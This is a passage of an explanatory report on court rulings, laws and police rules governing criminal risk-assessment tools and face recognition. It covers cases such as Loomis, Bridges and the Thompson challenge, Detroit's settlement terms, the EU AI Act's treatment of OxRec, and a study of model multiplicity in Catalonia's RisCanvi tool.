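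The court rejected these arguments but limited how judges could use the scores. Judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the decisive factor in a sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data and that Wisconsin had not validated the tool on its own population. They must also cite studies suggesting that COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

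Loomis did not bring a claim of racial discrimination, so the court did not decide whether COMPAS was biased by race. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score might be biased, but not whether the defendant's score is too high or by how much.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the federal prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, had challenged five tools that the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The court found that the service had known for years of concerns about using the tools on Indigenous prisoners and had not checked whether the tools were valid for them.

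The court did not find that the tools gave Indigenous prisoners the wrong scores. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including one of discrimination, for lack of evidence, and its decision could not be appealed.

The lack of local validation led to a warning in Wisconsin, while in Canada the failure to check was itself unlawful. Ewert challenged five tools, including Static-99. Dutch probation staff use a revised version of Static-99 for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Dutch inspectorate found no coding errors in the revised version, but the only Dutch validation used data from 1995 to 2002. The inspectorate found no Dutch validation for two related tools.

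### Bridges and the duty to check

The Court of Appeal in London took a similar approach to live face recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to police cameras scanning people in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest in the city. The court found that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that its data protection assessment was inadequate.

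The third fault concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes, among others. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex, either directly or through an independent test. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

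The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased and did not find it biased. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the police's use of the cameras was disproportionate. The force did not appeal. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later provided the kind of independent check that had been missing.

### Thompson and Carlo

In February 2024, live face recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Family resemblance is enough to explain the match, so the case is weak evidence of racial bias in the software.

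Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted later that year. They lost in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued only that the policy left officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. They did not claim that live face recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate.

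The court disagreed. The policy allows live face recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. According to the legal blog Inforrm, the force divides London into hexagons and treats the 25% with the highest crime rates in each local command area as crime hotspots.

A rule this clear makes it hard for officers to choose places on a whim, but sending cameras to high-crime areas can still affect some groups more than others. The claimants raised this possibility but did not bring a claim under the equality duty that had decided part of Bridges's case. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination "was no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues' *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*). On the arguments and evidence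 they had, they were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful.

No one challenged the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software, although Oswald and colleagues note that lowering the threshold below 0.6 introduced racial bias. The court therefore had no reason to decide whether the test was good enough or whether its results apply to use on the street.

The case also concerned the written policy, not whether officers follow it. Recent London watchlists contained 10,000 to 17,000 names, and the claimants suspected that police had used the same list in different places. The judges accepted that two lists of exactly the same size might be identical, but drew no conclusion. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened, reported that deployments identified an average of 0.06% of the people on the watchlist. For lists of this size, that is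 about six to ten people.

The claimants may yet get another hearing. Inforrm reported that Thompson intended to appeal.

### A face match as the only ground for arrest

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit, so no court decided whether his arrest was lawful. In an early ruling in November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio over his arrest for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

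The detective, who denies wrongdoing, argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. American officials have qualified immunity from lawsuits unless they violate such law, but the judge refused to apply it at this stage. Officials can usually appeal such a refusal before trial.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling does not establish that the detective relied on the match alone. The ruling also does not bind other courts, but if other judges adopt its reasoning, it could affect many of the police departments where The Washington Post found arrests made without independent evidence.

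Osorio is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and neither claim requires him to show that the software is racially biased. The rule the judge described would protect people from unsupported arrests even if the software made equally few mistakes for every group.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. The Act classes other systems that help law enforcement assess the risk of offending as "high-risk". The institutions that develop or use them must follow rules, including ones on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

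The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. It treats retrospective face searches as high-risk. Toxicity classifiers are not on its high-risk list.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as risk scores. Public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless they significantly change the design. The inspectorate recommends retraining OxRec on newer data, and if that counts as a significant design change, the rules could apply to OxRec sooner.

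The inspectorate says OxRec at first appears to fall under the Act's ban because it predicts offending from a profile. In its view, the tool is high-risk rather than banned because a probation officer considers other information and makes the final assessment. OxRec's legality under the Act therefore depends on staff using their own judgment, which the inspectorate feared they were giving up too easily.

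The probation service disputes that OxRec is AI, because it does not keep learning while in use. But the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree with the inspectorate on this point. They think it is harder to say whether OxRec meets the Act's requirement that an AI system can "infer" how to produce its results.

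OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to predict whether new people would reoffend. As in machine learning, a computer estimated the weight of each answer from data on past reoffending, but it estimated only the weights, because people had chosen the variables and the structure of the model in advance. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad definition of AI that would probably include OxRec, but they are not binding.

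Bijlsma and colleagues question why the inspectorate counted OxRec as AI but not Static-99R and its two companion tools. The inspectorate's reason is that people devised the scoring rules for those three tools, but the rules also came from statistical research.

A broad definition could extend the Act to ordinary statistical tools in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison. The Act lists the prediction of reoffending as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice will ultimately have to decide. Discrimination and data protection law apply to OxRec under either definition. The inspectorate found that the probation service had never done the privacy assessment that data protection law requires for such a tool.

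## Which safeguards have been tried and what they changed

Police forces, courts and legislatures have responded to wrongful arrests and biased scores with new rules, but few have collected the data needed to tell whether the rules work. The most common safeguard, a warning that a face match is only a lead, has often failed.

### A match is only a lead

Police may be warned that a face recognition match alone does not justify an arrest, to stop them from treating a similar face as an identification. Detroit made this a rule in 2019. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, the policy barred arrests based solely on a match, required a supervisor to approve the match, and allowed officers who broke it to be fired. Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match in 2023. According to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, police had received such a warning in most of the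 known wrongful arrests involving face recognition.

The rule did not define what counted as further evidence. In Detroit's known cases, detectives put the matched person in a photo line-up and treated the witness's choice as confirmation, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). The detectives could then claim to have followed the rule, although such a line-up is weak evidence.

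Officers also trusted the software too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The Washington Post found that police had described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match" in one report. In a 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print that a computer had ranked first. Few police departments keep records of their face searches, so supervisors and courts are unlikely to notice when officers ignore the warning.

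### Detroit's stricter rules

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to new police rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The table compares events in his case with the terms of the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

| What went wrong | Rule since 2024 |
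|---|---|
| The search used an unclear image taken from above | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list anything that makes a result less reliable |
| The software matched Williams's expired licence but not his current one | The search report must give the number and dates of the person's other photos in the database |
| The woman who picked him had only watched the video | Only eyewitnesses may view a photo line-up |
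| A detective had told her about the match, according to Williams's complaint | Police may not tell a witness that software produced a lead |
| The warrant request called the search result a "hit" | The search report, with its warnings about errors, must accompany the request |
| The warrant relied on the match and the line-up | Police need further independent, reliable evidence |

Detectives need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up, and the line-up may not include the photo the face recognition search returned. Two supervisors must approve a warrant request.

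BridgeDetroit reports that the department ran 28 face recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 total was 91% lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the new policy it introduced in August 2024, but the yearly totals do not show how much of the 2024 decline came before then.

Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but there is little evidence that each search has become safer. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. No wrongful arrest is publicly known to have resulted from a Detroit search since the settlement, but this is weak evidence because there have been so few searches. Three wrongful arrests are known from the earlier years, and Detroit handled about 215 search requests in 2020 and 2023 alone. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would be expected to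 lead to at most about 0.5 known wrongful arrests.

In 2020, 60% of Detroit police requests for face recognition searches produced a possible match. In 2025, only one of nine searches produced a lead, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026). Stricter review could explain the difference, because two examiners and a supervisor must now agree on a lead. The number of searches for Black people has fallen by more than 90% since 2020, but their share of searches has not fallen. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black males, and all but four of the people police searched for in 2020 were Black.

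The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face matches between 2017 and August 2023. If a case had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

### Indiana's law on line-ups

Indiana put part of this protection into state law in 2025. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who use the technology to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime.

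Requiring other evidence can protect a suspect even if the line-up remains unreliable. In the earlier invented example, a witness's choice of a lookalike raised the chance of guilt from 50% to only 57%. If other evidence had already raised that chance to 90%, the same line-up would raise it to 92%, so almost all the support for an arrest would come from the other evidence.

Yu and Wessler describe Indiana's law as similar to Detroit's rule, but the Indiana law restricts line-ups, not arrest warrants. An officer who skips the line-up and compares the two faces by eye, as police did in Kimberlee Williams's case, would not violate it. The law also sets no standard for how strong the other evidence must be and does not require police to report searches and line-ups, so its effect is hard to measure. Florida legislators proposed a similar rule in 2026, but their bills never received a hearing,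 according to the campaign group Right on Crime.

### Telling defendants about the search

Defendants who do not know about a face search cannot challenge it. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) examined records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the use of facial recognition. In some reports, officers wrote only that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means".

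Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only one in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the software. Police said that some searches had other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how many. After seeing a newspaper's findings, police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutor's office would not commit to reviewing the 186 cases.

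In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, accused of an armed robbery, was entitled to details of the face recognition search that had identified him. His lawyers had asked for the software's error rate, the full list of candidates and the qualifications of the person who chose him from it. The order covered 13 items, but the New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide the information. Prosecutors reduced the charges as a result. Arteaga, who had spent four years in jail awaiting trial, pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery. He maintains his innocence and says he took the plea to get back to his children.

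In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court confirmed defendants' right to disclosure in the murder case against Tybear Miles. It ruled that prosecutors were wrong to withhold which face recognition software investigators used and how they used it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The court also reversed part of an order for the same 13 items, and defendants are not entitled to the software's source code, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*. A defendant could still end up in Arteaga's position if police in another state ran the search.

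A clear legal duty can change what police do. In 2022, Colorado began requiring police to disclose their use of face recognition, and police in the city of Arvada gave the newspaper documents showing that they had disclosed every use since. Arvada is only one department, though, and the reporters found that police in places with disclosure rules often either rarely used the software or didn't disclose that they had used it.

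Disclosure to the defendant usually comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it can help end a wrongful detention. Quran Reid spent six days in jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. In a sworn statement, the detective had attributed Reid's name to "a credible source", and Reid learned about the face recognition software from his lawyer. The case ended after the lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the thief did not. Detroit requires police to attach the search report to a warrant request, so a judge can question the match before the arrest.

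### Bans and ways around them

By October 2024, at least 21 American cities and counties and the state of Vermont had banned police use of face recognition, according to The Washington Post. A ban doesn't depend on police following detailed rules, but officers in Austin and San Francisco evaded the bans there by secretly asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Austin later rewrote its policy to forbid such requests.

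These cases show that a ban has to cover requests to outside agencies as well as a force's own software. They leave open how often police evade bans, and whether bans reduce wrongful arrests or result in more unsolved crimes.

Legislators can also reverse restrictions. Virginia limited police use of face recognition in 2021, and a year later its Senate passed a bill to allow searches in specific criminal investigations and welfare cases, according to Public News Service (2022). Scott Surovell, who supported the bill, said police could use the results to clear people but not to establish grounds for an arrest. Montana requires a warrant before police request a face search for a serious crime, except in an emergency, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance*. The warrant requirement limits which searches police can run, but a judge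 who approves a search cannot know whether its result will be wrong.

### Local tests and records of outcomes

A tool may work well for one population and poorly for another. The Dutch test of OxRec revealed this problem before probation staff began using the tool, but it could not have revealed the coding mistakes in their software.

A test also helps only if the institution acts on the result. British police chiefs raised their face recognition threshold after the National Physical Laboratory found bias, then reversed this a month later. In the United States, Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested face recognition as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

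Institutions also need to record what happens after they adopt a tool. Detroit publishes the race and sex of the people it searches for but not arrest figures, so nobody can check whom the errors harm. The yearly reviews of PATTERN compare outcomes by race and have repeatedly found the same kind of miscalibration, but they have not fixed it.

Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its live face recognition watchlists, which makes its alerts hard to interpret. Suppose half of the people its cameras correctly identify are Black. If half of the watchlist is also Black, Black people on it are as likely as others to be found. If only a quarter of the watchlist is Black, they are three times as likely to be found. The force would also need to know how often people from each group on the list walk past the cameras before it could attribute that difference to the software.

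### When equally accurate models disagree

Developers can often build several models that predict reoffending about equally well but rate the same prisoner differently, so a prisoner's rating depends partly on which model the developers happened to choose. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, propose giving each prisoner the lowest rating that any of the models produces. Singh argues that a higher score received by chance would be hard to justify, according to idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026).

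Researchers studied RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, using records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. People counted as reoffending if they returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Some released prisoners return to serve a sentence for an older crime, so the researchers worked with specialists at the Catalan justice department to write a program that excluded those cases. Measuring reoffending this way avoids some problems with arrest records, but it still depends on whom police catch and courts convict.

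Singh and Castillo then built 78 simple points-based models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models use the same 43 kinds of information as RisCanvi, and a prisoner's progress can never raise the score. The researchers tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Under the lowest-risk rule, the system predicts reoffending only if all 78 models predict it.

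| Results for people released in 2019 | Current RisCanvi | Single new model, average | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The lowest-risk rule made more correct predictions overall than a single new model did. Based on the published rates, it would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people but miss about 80 more who reoffended.

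The gain in accuracy may come more from the data than from the rule. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. The training share was higher because the researchers included only reoffenders among people released between 2015 and 2018, as they could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison for five years. A model trained on such data will tend to predict reoffending too often, and a rule that lowers scores will correct some of this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this but note that any agency training a model on recent releases would face the same problem.

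Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, hardly changed, so the rule mostly removed false positives but added false negatives. A higher threshold for a single model might have much the same effect, but the prisoner's rating would still depend on which model the developers chose.

The current tool, RisCanvi, rarely flags anyone, so it misses most reoffenders but wrongly flags few people. Even with the lowest-risk rule, the new system would wrongly flag about 300 more of the people released in 2019. Whether that made decisions harsher would depend on how staff used the ratings.

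Under the lowest-risk rule, which gives each prisoner the lowest rating from any model, the largest gap in false positive rates between groups defined by age, sex or nationality was only 0.5 percentage points. But women made up under 4% of releases, so the 2019 test probably included only about 70, too few for a precise comparison. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's rating but never raise it, so the ratings also depend on how many models are used. Someone would have to decide which models to include, and nobody has yet tested how prison staff would use the ratings.

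### Repair the tools or stop using them

The digital rights group EFF argues that police face recognition is too dangerous and invasive even if fully accurate. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the drop in Detroit's searches but told BridgeDetroit that the number should be zero. The failure of lead-only rules supports their case, since many departments promised to corroborate matches and then did not. Better software would not solve that problem and could make officers trust a wrong match more.

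Supporters of police use can answer that investigations also go wrong without face recognition. Mistaken witnesses contributed to the convictions in 986 US exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, according to The Washington Post. Police also credit face recognition with helping to solve difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined it with phone location data and social media posts. The Michigan State Police says a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive.

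The exonerations show that witnesses are unreliable, but they don't show that face searches make investigations more reliable, because a search can lead a witness to pick a lookalike. The best argument for keeping the technology is that strict rules might preserve useful leads while preventing wrongful arrests of lookalikes. Detroit is trying such rules, but without arrest figures nobody can tell whether they have worked.

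Police who do not run a face search may have no suspect, but a judge or parole board has to make a decision with or without a risk score. A court that abandons the score relies more on human judgement, which can also be biased. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate rating. Singh and Castillo cite research by Portela and colleagues (2025) showing that both lay people and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. Researchers can test a published formula on thousands of cases and correct it, which is much harder to do with a judge's reasoning.

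In Dane County, following the risk assessment tool's recommendations in every case would have been harsher on non-white people than the judge was. Correcting a score does not control how officials use it. In Catalonia, prison staff lowered some high RisCanvi ratings and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original ratings to oppose parole, according to reporting that Singh and Castillo cite.

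Barabas and colleagues (2018) argue for using data to find out what would help people avoid reoffending, instead of predicting who will reoffend. Singh and Castillo agree that rehabilitation needs models designed for that purpose, but they say these would be hard to build in Catalonia, where prisons often miss the assessments due every six months. They add that Catalan law requires a risk assessment before release, so the prisons cannot stop assessing risk.
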